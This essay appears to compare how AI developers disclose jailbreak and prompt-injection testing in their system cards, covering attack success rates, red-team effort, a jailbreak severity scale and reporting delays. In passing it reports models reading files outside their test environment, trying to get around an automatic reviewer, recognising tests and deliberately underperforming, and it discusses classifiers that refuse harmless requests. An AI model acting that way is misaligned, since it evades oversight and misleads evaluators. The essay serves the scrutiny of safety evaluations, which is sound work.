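In June, Anthropic tested prompt injection only on Claude Mythos 5, which lacks Fable 5's extra safeguards. It reasoned that testing Fable 5 would mix up the model's behaviour with that of its classifiers. The two share the same weights, so Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 inherited Mythos 5's resistance, and that the classifiers and the switch to an older model were "an additional layer of protection on top".

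In September, Anthropic published results for Fable 5 itself. Both cards describe a Shade attacker with 40 coding scenarios and 200 attempts at each.

| Version of the same model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, June card | 0.45% | 8 of 40 |
| Fable 5, September card | 9.70% | 31 of 40 |

These rates were measured without the prompt-injection detectors. Fable 5 did about twenty times worse than Mythos 5 because the cyber classifier reacted to the coding scenarios and diverted 99% of the requests to Opus 4.8, which is much easier to hijack. Opus 4.8 had scored 7.03% in June, so Fable 5's 9.70% is about what one would expect from a system that is almost entirely Opus 4.8, although Gray Swan may have changed its attacker a little between the two cards.

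A safeguard against malicious users had thus made ordinary users more vulnerable to third parties, at least in these scenarios, and the June card gave readers the opposite impression. Anthropic found the problem by testing the product people use. It published the explanation along with the numbers and says it is working on how the classifiers interact. The effect did not appear on the Gray Swan benchmark, where attacks succeeded about equally rarely against both models, once in 1,653 runs when Opus 4.8 answered and four times in 5,471 when Fable 5.1 did.

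### The June bug bounty

The human effort behind the June card was much larger. SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, reported from the card that a public bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws, had drawn about 100,000 attempts on Fable 5's safeguards over an estimated 1,000 hours. It produced no universal jailbreak and two that worked on particular tasks, which Anthropic called "simpler, more dual-use". A private bounty with 2,000 submissions found nothing. 10a Labs tried for 20 hours to get Opus 4.8, running with Fable's safeguards, to produce ransomware, but failed.

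A hundred thousand attempts in 1,000 hours is one every 36 seconds. Trajectory Labs later sent requests at a similar pace, one every 41 seconds. An "attempt" in the bounty is therefore probably a single message, and people must have tried far fewer separate ideas. The hours are a better measure of effort, though they are an estimate.

For most of its June red-teaming, Anthropic also chose tasks that models at the level of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. This was a sensible precaution, because if the attackers failed, the likely reason was the safeguards and not the model's lack of skill. It is half of the positive control that Kaur asks for. The other half would be to show that the same attackers can break weaker safeguards.

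The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got further than most testers. Anthropic gave it the final launch version of the safeguards, and within a few hours its red-teamers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single-message questions about offensive hacking. By contrast, SC Media reports that an unnamed outside partner found Fable 5 complied with no single-message requests of this kind. The institute was still red-teaming when it wrote its statement for the card, so the card gives only its interim results.

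Anthropic wrote in June that it expected its classifiers to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". Few developers offer a prediction that outsiders could check, but Anthropic didn't define survival. The institute had already refuted the prediction if one jailbreak for single questions counts as a failure, but not if only a universal jailbreak does. The robustness section of the September card contains no such prediction, only the remark that Anthropic doesn't expect the classifiers to be perfectly robust.

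### The jailbreak that prompted export controls

On July 1, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic had redeployed the models after a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls. Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases".

The episode showed what happened when everybody could try, which no card published on release day can report. The 99% figure is harder to use because it describes one known technique after Anthropic had built a defence against it, which makes it closer to a static test than an adaptive one. Readers would need to know how many cases there were and whether the attackers could change the technique after the classifier had blocked it. Even with a 1% chance per try, an attacker becomes more likely to succeed with repeated attempts.

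Anthropic keeps a changelog at the front of the June card. The entries for June 11 and June 25 cover corrected figures, a broken link and American spelling, among other things, but do not mention a jailbreak. The card describes breaking the cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" but does not disclose that a technique for doing so led to government action within about three weeks of the release.

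The redeployment also had a downside for legitimate users. Anthropic explained in a follow-up post that it had given Fable 5 a wider "safety margin" than earlier models, so the classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. Readers need to know this when comparing the robustness of models, because a classifier can always stop more attacks by blocking more requests of every kind. Anthropic reports in the September card that Fable 5.1 blocks much less defensive coding work than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5.

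### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In the same post, Anthropic proposed a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. Its main reason is that developers and governments have no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. People use the same word for jailbreaks that unlock a minor misbehaviour and for those that make a model far more dangerous. Anthropic drafted the scale with industry partners and has asked for criticism. A jailbreak had led to export controls, so the company also had an obvious interest in a scale that ranks many jailbreaks as minor, though that doesn't make its reasoning wrong.

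The scale has five levels: informational (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) and critical (4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating starts from scores on four axes.

- *Capability gain.* How far does the technique take an attacker beyond the tools already available? If the answer is "no further", scoring stops and the jailbreak is at level 0.
- *Breadth.* On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
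- *Ease of weaponization.* How much effort and skill does somebody who already knows the technique need to turn it into a working attack?
- *Discoverability.* How easily could an attacker get hold of the technique? A public one gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero.

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level. Anthropic cannot lower this level but may raise it, for example if it has no quick way to fix the problem or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another.

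A jailbreak's rating can change over time even if the jailbreak stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of the Log4Shell vulnerability. A jailbreak that got a model to find this flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is reasonable for a measure of present danger, but it also means that a jailbreak's rating can fall because competitors have released stronger models, even if the safeguards haven't improved.

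### "No critical severity jailbreak"

Anthropic said in September that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. Critical is the top severity level, so the statement doesn't rule out jailbreaks at level 3. Anthropic doesn't report how many jailbreaks it knows of at each level.

A jailbreak of Fable 5 had prompted export controls, so the model's inclusion means that Anthropic must have either rated the technique below critical or found the evidence for a higher rating insufficient. The robustness section gives neither the technique's level nor its four scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government overreacted or the scale is too lenient.

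The discoverability axis complicates claims made before release. At that stage, most of the jailbreaks a developer knows about come from its own staff and contracted testers, who generally keep them confidential. These techniques can score zero on one of the four axes simply because of who found them. This makes a "critical" rating harder to reach, though Anthropic could compensate by using its discretion to raise levels. The draft's wording is also ambiguous. A technique that is "so easy to find that it might as well be public" gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. An easy jailbreak that a contractor finds on the first afternoon and reports only to Anthropic fits both descriptions.

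The rule has some merit, because a technique is less dangerous while it is secret, and a scale that ignored this would give researchers no credit for discretion. But a system card is supposed to inform readers about the model, and secrecy depends on who knows the technique. If another person finds it next month, the rule implies that the rating should rise even though the model is the same.

Anthropic wrote the scale, scores the findings and announces the result. The floor rule prevents it from rounding a total down, but the most important judgements are in the scores themselves. For example, the rating of Trajectory Labs' four assisted exploits depends on whether less capable models could do the same unaided, a comparison the card doesn't report. Anthropic expects that they could, in which case the capability gain is zero and so is the level. If they couldn't, the level might be higher.

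### Tests that change from card to card

Anthropic has long published attack success rates over repeated attempts. An early example reported rates for Claude Opus 4.5 at one, ten and a hundred attempts, and Anthropic used the same numbers of attempts in June on a Gray Swan benchmark with 19 scenarios. Attacks on Mythos 5, its predecessor Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 all succeeded 0.1% of the time at one attempt. The models differed only in their rates within a hundred attempts, which were 4.8% for Mythos 5, 6.1% for Mythos Preview and 9.6% for Opus 4.8.

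In September, Anthropic used a newer benchmark and stopped at 15 attempts, by which point 1.0% of attacks on Fable 5.1 had succeeded. If attempts are independent, the rate within 100 attempts would be between 1% and 6.5%. So readers can't tell whether Fable 5.1 would have done better or worse than Mythos 5 did within 100 attempts, even if the benchmarks were equally hard.

Anthropic had a good reason to switch benchmarks, because its models had scored close to perfect on the old one for several releases and it had kept reporting those results only for consistency. Harder tests have appeared all year, and Anthropic already advertised "new, higher-difficulty assessments" in its February card for Claude Opus 4.6. The best way to keep results comparable is to run older models on the new test, as Anthropic did in September. On the new benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 6.5% of the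 time against Fable 5, 4.8% against Opus 5 and 1.0% against Fable 5.1. Readers can therefore compare models fairly safely within one card, but usually not across cards.

Corrections are another reason to prefer the latest card. Gray Swan discovered that some runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards had allowed the model to reason before answering. Anthropic explains the error in the September card and gives corrected results.

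### Missing from the September card

The September section on cyber robustness contains no findings from the UK AI Security Institute and no bug-bounty results, though each had its own heading in June. When Anthropic published the severity scale, it invited researchers to report Fable 5 jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, but the card published two months later gives no count of submissions. Anthropic doesn't explain these omissions. The institute may not have tested the new version, and some of the earlier evidence may carry over because Fable 5.1 blocks largely the same exchanges as Fable 5. But the September card itself reports 74 hours of outside effort, down from more than a thousand in June.

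The thinner outside testing matters more because, according to the same card, external evaluators caught recent incidents of misbehaviour by the model that Anthropic's internal evaluations missed. In one incident, the model read files outside its test environment.

The September card has a larger gap on biology. It has a section on attacks against the cybersecurity safeguards but no equivalent for the biological safeguards, which Anthropic kept from Fable 5. Anthropic believes the new model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon.

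Anthropic gives a reason for one restriction. It now requires external evaluations to run with its blocking classifiers on because it is tightening security as its models become more capable. Gray Swan's benchmark therefore can't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled the requests that the classifiers diverted to an older model. Anthropic also redacted parts of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which has a section on changes to the scope of redactions.

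The cyber results also apply only to Fable. Shortly before it released version 5.2, Anthropic expanded the programmes that give approved customers access to Mythos. Protection against misuse by those customers depends largely on how well Anthropic vets them, which attacks on Fable's classifiers don't test.

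## What do OpenAI's system cards disclose?

OpenAI's recent system cards give better information about automated attacks than about human ones. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, which came out on September 3, 2026, OpenAI describes a well-designed adaptive jailbreak test and estimates the computing power it used to look for new jailbreaks. Four outside red-teaming firms also attacked the model's safeguards, but OpenAI doesn't name them or say how long they worked.

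Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk framework. The rating means that, with the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated November 17.

### Four tests of robustness

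The robustness chapter of the Astra card has four main tests. GPT-Red is OpenAI's automated red-teaming agent.

| Test | Does the attacker adapt? | Attempts | Grader | Production safeguards | Result for Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static jailbreaks | No | Fixed list of prompts | Not named | Off | Refused 91.5% to 98.3%, depending on topic |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks | Yes | Several budgets | Not named | Off | Shown in a chart |
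| Prompt injection, GPT-Red | Left to the GPT-5.6 card | Not stated | Not named | Not stated | Resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks |
| Prompt injection, Gray Swan | No | Up to 15 per scenario | Not named | On | 8.5% success within 15 attempts |

OpenAI switched off its production safeguards for the jailbreak tests to measure the model's own resistance. The scores therefore measure roughly how much protection remains if an attacker gets past the classifiers, not how often an attack on ChatGPT would work.

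### The static set

The static prompts came from attacker models that OpenAI had instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts and 59.0% of the cyber prompts. Astra refused 97.3% and 91.5%, respectively. In a separate post about Astra's development, OpenAI cites the two cyber figures as evidence of progress.

Astra has surely improved, but the comparison probably overstates the improvement. The attackers targeted models like Sol, and prompts written to beat Astra would lower its score. OpenAI acknowledges that low scores for the older models are to be expected and says they don't reflect ordinary traffic.

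OpenAI also took half the prompts in each category from an attacker it had held out of training, to check whether Astra had merely learned to recognise the attackers used in training. This is a good control, but OpenAI published only the combined scores. If Astra refused every cyber prompt from the attackers used in training, a combined score of 91.5% would mean it refused only 83% of those from the held-out attacker.

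OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for the scores, which Anthropic doesn't do for its automated prompt-injection attacks. OpenAI doesn't state the number of prompts, but the width of the intervals suggests roughly 350 to 400 per category. That would mean about 30 of the cyber attacks still worked on Astra without its other safeguards.

Older OpenAI cards show how much the score depends on the choice of attacks. OpenAI based its jailbreak tests for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 on StrongReject, an academic test of known jailbreaks. Both the old set and the new one cover violence. On the old set, OpenAI found that GPT-5's reasoning model avoided unsafe output 99.9% of the time. On the new set, GPT-5.5 Thinking refused 22.3% of moderate requests and 38.0% of severe ones. OpenAI's models are unlikely to have become that much weaker, so the attacks must have become much stronger.

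### The multi-turn test

The multi-turn test is adaptive, and each attempt can run over several messages. An attacker gets *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. The score is one minus the attacker's success rate within *n* attempts, and OpenAI plots it for a range of values of *n*. OpenAI kept these attackers out of training too, and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained against.

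This is the right way to measure resistance to a persistent attacker. However, OpenAI gives the results only in the chart. The surrounding text doesn't say how many messages make up an attempt, how many harmful goals the attackers pursued, or who or what scored the replies. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published on the same day as the card, describes Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than Sol, including in longer exchanges, but readers have to estimate the size of the difference from the chart.

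A model can also score well on these tests by refusing too many requests. OpenAI later added results for two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Luna refused 87.5% of the static cyber attacks and Sol 79.8%, although Luna did worse than Sol in the other four categories. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

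### Prompt injection

In the GPT-Red test of indirect prompt injection, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the share that succeeded fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI averages the rate over queries and doesn't report how many scenarios the attacker broke at least once, so readers can't tell how much repeated attempts would help an attacker.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's approach both to train Astra against prompt injection and to test it. OpenAI explains which attackers it held out of training for the jailbreak tests, but doesn't say whether it held any out for the prompt injection tests, so Astra may have become good at resisting GPT-Red in particular.

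The Gray Swan result is a useful check because the attacks came from outside OpenAI. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions, covering coding, computer use and other tools. With safeguards on, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic reported 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 on what appears to be almost the same benchmark. This is the closest thing to a shared test in the two companies' September cards, and Anthropic reported the better result. But Anthropic leaves out models that the contestants had targeted, and OpenAI doesn't state whether contestants had targeted Astra or Sol.

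### Attacks on the complete system

OpenAI also attacked Astra with its safeguards on. The card summarizes this work, and a longer internal report contains details that could help attackers. OpenAI's leadership relied on the internal report when it approved the launch. Readers therefore know that OpenAI has withheld details and why, but not which of the missing figures are in the internal report.

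The company replayed old jailbreaks, varied them systematically, and ran automated searches for new ones. For much of this work, its red-teamers could read Astra's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. Ordinary attackers can't see either, so a failed search would be stronger evidence than usual that the safeguards hold. The old cyber jailbreaks and their variants produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

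ExploitBench suits this purpose because Astra earns full marks on it in OpenAI's capability tests, even at the lowest reasoning setting, so lack of skill is unlikely to explain the failures. The benchmark normally gives credit for 16 steps, from reaching the flawed code to running any code the attacker wants. But for the old jailbreaks, OpenAI reports only that there were no "qualifying exploit outcomes", so an attack that completed most of the steps could have counted as a complete failure.

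The searches for new techniques found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI responded with mitigations that it is still testing. OpenAI doesn't disclose how many jailbreaks there were, how widely each one worked, or how often they worked after the mitigations.

OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind. It says it aims to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" to discover one. The obvious way to check would be to report how long its own searches took to find each jailbreak, with and without the privileged access. OpenAI must have at least rough figures, because it ran the searches.

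The Astra system card reports a different measure of effort, computing time. Part of the automated red-teaming used the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 23 years of running one chip. This figure covers only the computing Astra used to answer, not what the attacking models used, so the total was larger.

The GPU-hour estimate shows that OpenAI made a serious effort, but it is hard to use for anything else. The same number of GPU-hours could cover many short prompts or far fewer long agent sessions. A higher number in the next card would not necessarily mean a more thorough search either, since OpenAI says newer attackers like GPT-Red achieve more with the same computing power.

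The four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A qualifying jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then checked how much of its capability the model kept. This second check is sensible, because a jailbreak that leaves the model unable to write working code is much less dangerous. The firms used a special testing interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked each request.

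OpenAI doesn't disclose the thresholds for these criteria or how many techniques fell short of them. OpenAI found jailbreaks in its own searches and the firms found none that qualified, but the two results may not conflict. OpenAI's staff could see more of the system, may have worked for longer, and may have counted a lower level of assistance as a success.

OpenAI writes that the firms have tested its models across several launches and refined their methods over time. The firms' results against earlier safeguards could have served as the positive control that Kaur recommends, but the card doesn't report them.

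These tests mostly leave out OpenAI's ability to restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly attempt attacks. Measuring success within a large number of attempts therefore somewhat overstates the risk, at least from an attacker with only a few accounts.

However, OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme lets vetted defenders use Astra for security work that the standard safeguards block. The model then completes 92% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 2.4% under the standard safeguards. Anyone who took over such an account might not need a jailbreak. OpenAI includes compromised accounts in its threat model and makes individual members turn on extra account security, but its red-teaming results don't mention this configuration.

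### Human testers

The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 reportedly lists more than 5,000 hours of red-teaming by over 400 outside testers, an average of about 12 hours each. Readers can't tell from this total how hard anyone tried to break a particular safeguard unless OpenAI also reports the hours spent on each topic. A thousand hours would be a substantial test if spent on biology alone, but would allow only 20 hours per topic if spread over fifty.

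The Astra card discloses less about outside jailbreak testing. It reports that four firms took part but doesn't name them or give the number of testers or the hours they worked. OpenAI named Microsoft's red team in the GPT-5 card and names Gray Swan in this one, so it doesn't withhold the names of outside groups as a general policy. The four firms may have asked for anonymity, but OpenAI could still have published their hours.

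Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews both OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards, called the GPT-5.6 card "a light read" in June and said OpenAI's cards lack many things that Anthropic's contain. The September cards support his comparison on human effort against the cyber safeguards, because Anthropic named its three outside firms and gave the hours for one of them. However, OpenAI's confidence intervals and held-out attacker are strengths of its reporting on static jailbreaks.

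### The regression in GPT-6.2

In the overview of the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI discloses that it adjusted the refusal boundaries of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for high-risk requests after "observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) approved of how plainly OpenAI stated this and noted that the problem "was partly mitigated".

OpenAI disclosed that both models had become easier to jailbreak in some respect and that it changed them in response. It didn't disclose how much easier, and the word "regression" doesn't indicate the size, since OpenAI used the same word in the earlier Astra card for a lower score on hateful images that it considered statistically insignificant. This regression was presumably larger, because it led OpenAI to change two models, but it could have been a few percentage points or fifty.

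The repair is even harder to assess. A stricter refusal boundary makes a model decline more kinds of request, which can reduce successful jailbreaks without making the model any harder to fool. For example, if the newspaper stopped its crossword chatbot from discussing the ten hardest clues, fewer answers would get out, but the solver who pretends to be the editor would still get the rest.

Stricter refusals also hinder legitimate users. SecureBio, a group that tests AI models for biological risks, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, both with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. OpenAI published both changes, so readers can debate whether the tradeoff is a good one.

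A similar account of GPT-6.2 would need the success rate of the same adaptive attack against GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 before the adjustment, and GPT-6.2 after it. It would also need the share of harmless requests that GPT-6.2 refused before and after the adjustment. The sentence in the overview contains none of these numbers. If the adjustment only partly fixed the problem, as Mowshowitz writes, the released models are still easier to jailbreak in some respect than their predecessor.

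One outside measurement suggests that a regression could be large. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early variant with its biological classifiers off refused 2.1% of requests on one test, while an updated variant refused all of them, as earlier models had. But the test used direct requests, not jailbreaks, so it may not have measured the regression that OpenAI had in mind.

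GPT-6.2 Astra also shows more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it is being tested. Mowshowitz expects this to make evaluations more misleading and thinks similar scores may hide a decline. The argument is mainly about the model's own conduct, but it could apply to jailbreaks too. A model might refuse a request it classes as a likely test and grant the same request to a real attacker.

### Change logs and addenda

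OpenAI puts a dated change log at the front of its main cards. By September 29, the log for GPT-6 Astra had six entries. In them, OpenAI corrected health scores after finding a misconfigured test, clarified that the absence of failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable, and added appendices on new models and products. No entry concerned jailbreaks, although OpenAI says it continues to test for them after release and has a rapid response team.

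The appendices also show how sensitive scores can be to small changes in a test. OpenAI measured how often GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had blocked its action. The rate was 5% in the original card and 7.3% when OpenAI reran the model on a slightly updated version of the test. If OpenAI hadn't disclosed the update, readers would have taken the increase for a change in the model.

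OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.6 in June 2026 with a limited preview, before general release. The card's list of the most important things to know about safety had five items in that version and six in the later one. Publishing early gives outsiders a chance to object before most people can use the model, but anyone who cites the card has to specify which version.

Smaller updates usually get a short addendum. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, a web page that collects the company's safety reports, lists several from October 2026 alone. Their structure varies. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an addendum from October 7, has a heading for multi-turn jailbreak tests but none for static ones. The addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra, which was released later that month, has a single heading for jailbreaks.

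An addendum avoids repetition, but it can leave readers relying on tests of an older model. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August, it referred readers to the original card for the safeguards. In September, it gave GPT-6 Sol and Luna the safeguards described in the GPT-5.6 card. But some of those safeguards are classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and OpenAI says it must train and tune them separately for each model. An attack that failed against the old classifiers could therefore work against the new ones, even if the design is the same.

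For the August update, OpenAI ran all its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, because most people use the models that way, and its capability tests at the highest. The safety tests give a fair picture of ordinary use, but an attacker would choose whichever available setting was easiest to break.

In 2025, some OpenAI releases had no system card at first, or none at all. OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes reports, about three weeks before publishing its card in February. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a card, explaining that the model was not a frontier model. That may have been a reasonable judgement about the model's capabilities, but outsiders had no system card in which to check how well the model resisted jailbreaks.

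## What do other developers disclose, and how soon after release?

In 2025, Google and xAI, the developer of the Grok models, each let the public use a leading model for weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Google's reports have since grown from six pages to more than 90. xAI released a later model and its card on the same day, but its cards leave out most of what a reader needs to interpret a jailbreak test. Developers that let anyone download a model have a different problem, because most safeguards don't come with the download.

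The delay depends partly on which event counts as the release, so the table lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon twice.

| Model and report | Access began | Report published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first card | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, technical report | March 25, 2025 | June 2025 | About three months |
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 42 days |
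| Grok 4 Fast | September 19, 2025 | September 19, 2025 | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon, vetted partners | September 30, 2026 | October 2026 | At most 31 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon, public | October 13, 2026 | October 2026 | At most 18 days |

The August date for Grok 4 is the date of the card's last update, so the card may have first appeared earlier. Google dates the Argon report only by month.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro episode

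On March 25, 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental available to anyone for free. It published nothing about safety testing that day, according to *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. On April 3, Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that the model had no card because the release was "experimental".

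Six days later, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described this as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Google told Fortune, which published the article, that it had tested the model internally before release, but didn't answer direct questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute had taken part.

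Google released the first card on April 16, together with a "Preview" version of the model. The six-page card didn't mention outside testing. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, found its information on safety tests "meager", while Google called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate". On April 28, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but didn't name them.

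Google said in the May version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it publishes one detailed technical report per model family, after the models become generally available. It published the report for this family, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), in June. According to PauseAI, none of the reports that Google had published by then named the outside testers or disclosed whether governments had been involved.

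In late August, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They demanded that Google define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, commit to a timetable for publishing safety reports, and name every government agency and independent organisation that tested each model, with dates (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

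Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that its models undergo checks "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and it gave TIME the same statement. Google could have named this one outside tester in the first card, but did so five months after the release, in an email to journalists. In its statement, Google did not say when the institute tested the model, whether the institute attacked the safeguards, or what it found.

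The letter concerned the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges that Google signed at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Whether Google broke them depends on which pledge is at issue, and PauseAI cites two. The first is to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Google said it had done so, and a late report doesn't prove otherwise, so PauseAI accuses it only of violating the spirit of that pledge.

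The second pledge is to explain how, if at all, outside actors such as governments take part in assessing risks. PauseAI has the better argument here, because journalists asked Google that question in April and got no answer. But the pledge as PauseAI quotes it has no deadline, so Google could argue that its August statement was late but sufficient.

### Does an experimental release need a card?

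Exempting early versions has some merit. Developers often change a model after the first users have tried it, so a card for one version may be wrong about the next. Writing a full report on every version would also take time that people could spend testing.

But that defence doesn't fit Gemini 2.5 Pro. PauseAI describes the Preview version, which got a card, as essentially the same model as the Experimental version, which didn't, so the three-week wait didn't save readers from an outdated card. Google said it had tested the model before release, so it already had results it could have reported, and it had considered them good enough to go ahead.

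The word "experimental" also suggests limits that this release didn't have. The people running an experiment ordinarily decide who takes part, but anyone could use this model for free, and Google was advertising that it beat competitors on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". If Google had given the model only to a few hundred testers under contract, hardly anyone else would have needed a card in March. As it was, anyone who wanted to misuse the model had access to it, and the label didn't affect how it would respond.

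If a model may still change, the developer can state which version it tested. In its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card*, xAI says it ran all the tests on a "near-final release checkpoint", a version of the model saved shortly before release. Readers then know that results for the released model may differ slightly, which is much better than having no results.

Like Google, OpenAI and xAI have published system cards late. OpenAI's card for deep research came about three weeks after the product, and xAI took nearly twice as long to publish one for Grok 4.

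### From six pages to ninety

Google published its Frontier Safety Framework, a procedure for assessing severe risks, in May 2024 and updated it in February 2025, a month before releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro. For its next flagship model, it reported on that procedure in a separate document, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November, the same month as the model. The framework then covered four areas: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation. It also included an exploratory approach to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

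Google named several outside testers in its launch announcement for Gemini 3, including the UK AI Security Institute, but did not name them in the model's safety documents. According to a criticism on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, testers named in a safety report can at least confirm its basic facts on release day, even if their own reports take longer. Without the names, readers can't tell which organisation made which finding.

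Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is far more substantial. It covers the framework assessment, the safeguards and the model's own conduct, with separate headings for independent outside testing on weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. Under weapons, Google also discusses whether the model recognised that it was being tested and whether it deliberately underperformed.

Google's section on adversarial robustness is about four pages long. Roughly two pages explain how Google evaluates the severity of jailbreaks and the model's resistance to them, about one covers cybersecurity, and about one covers chemical and biological harm. That last page is an advantage over Anthropic's September card, which has no section on attacks against its biological safeguards.

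A claim that testers found no serious jailbreak means little until the reader knows what counts as serious, so it is sensible to explain severity before giving results. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each use different criteria to judge jailbreaks of their own models. Anthropic's draft scale gives a technique a lower score if few people know about it, while OpenAI considers how capable the model remains after a jailbreak. Readers can't safely rank the companies' models by severity ratings unless the companies apply one scale to the same jailbreaks.

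The headings for independent testing are in the chapters that assess dangerous capabilities, and the chapter on safeguards has none. Outsiders may still have attacked the safeguards, but readers have no obvious place to look for an outside jailbreak team's hours, access and findings. Anthropic's September card has a place for these details, though it is incomplete.

Most people will have learned about Argon's protections from shorter accounts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a company blog post from October 13, sets out Google's approach. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Punto Informatico, 2026), an Italian news article based on that post, describes three layers of real-time protection against jailbreaks. One analyses the request and the conversation around it, another looks inside the model for dangerous inputs that seem harmless, and a third monitors the model's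 reasoning and can stop the conversation if a problem arises.

The article also reports that Argon follows hidden instructions in only 0.7% of cases. That is lower than the 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and the 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra on Gray Swan's benchmarks, but those rates allow up to 15 attempts. The article doesn't give the number of attempts behind the 0.7%, describe the attacker or specify which safeguards were on. If the 0.7% is a rate per attempt and every target is equally hard, the rate within 15 attempts would be about 10%. If it allows for repeated attempts, Argon may be the most resistant of the three.

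Argon also blocks more weapons-related requests than earlier Gemini models, according to the same article. As with OpenAI's stricter refusals, readers would also need to know how many harmless requests it blocks.

### When should the clock start?

On September 30, two weeks before the public launch, Google announced that it would withhold Argon from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The first users were vetted cybersecurity defenders in Google's Fairwind Program. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that they got the model without its usual guardrails.

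Under the definition that the UK parliamentarians proposed, this wasn't a deployment, because the public couldn't use the model. The time to disclosure would have been counted from October 13. That seems right for jailbreak results. Nobody needs to jailbreak a model without guardrails, and Google improved its protections for the public launch, so results from September would have described safeguards that were about to change.

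It seems wrong for the rest of the report. Google said that Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. A model that can do this is a risk if somebody steals a partner's password, however few partners there are. At that stage, outsiders would want to know what the model can do, how Google vets its partners, and how Google tries to detect stolen accounts. Google's report has a section on the Fairwind Program, but those questions arose on September 30.

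A developer could therefore report on capabilities and access controls when the first outside users get the model, and on attacks against the public safeguards when the model is released to the public. This needn't be a great burden, since OpenAI published a full system card for GPT-5.6 when it was only in limited preview.

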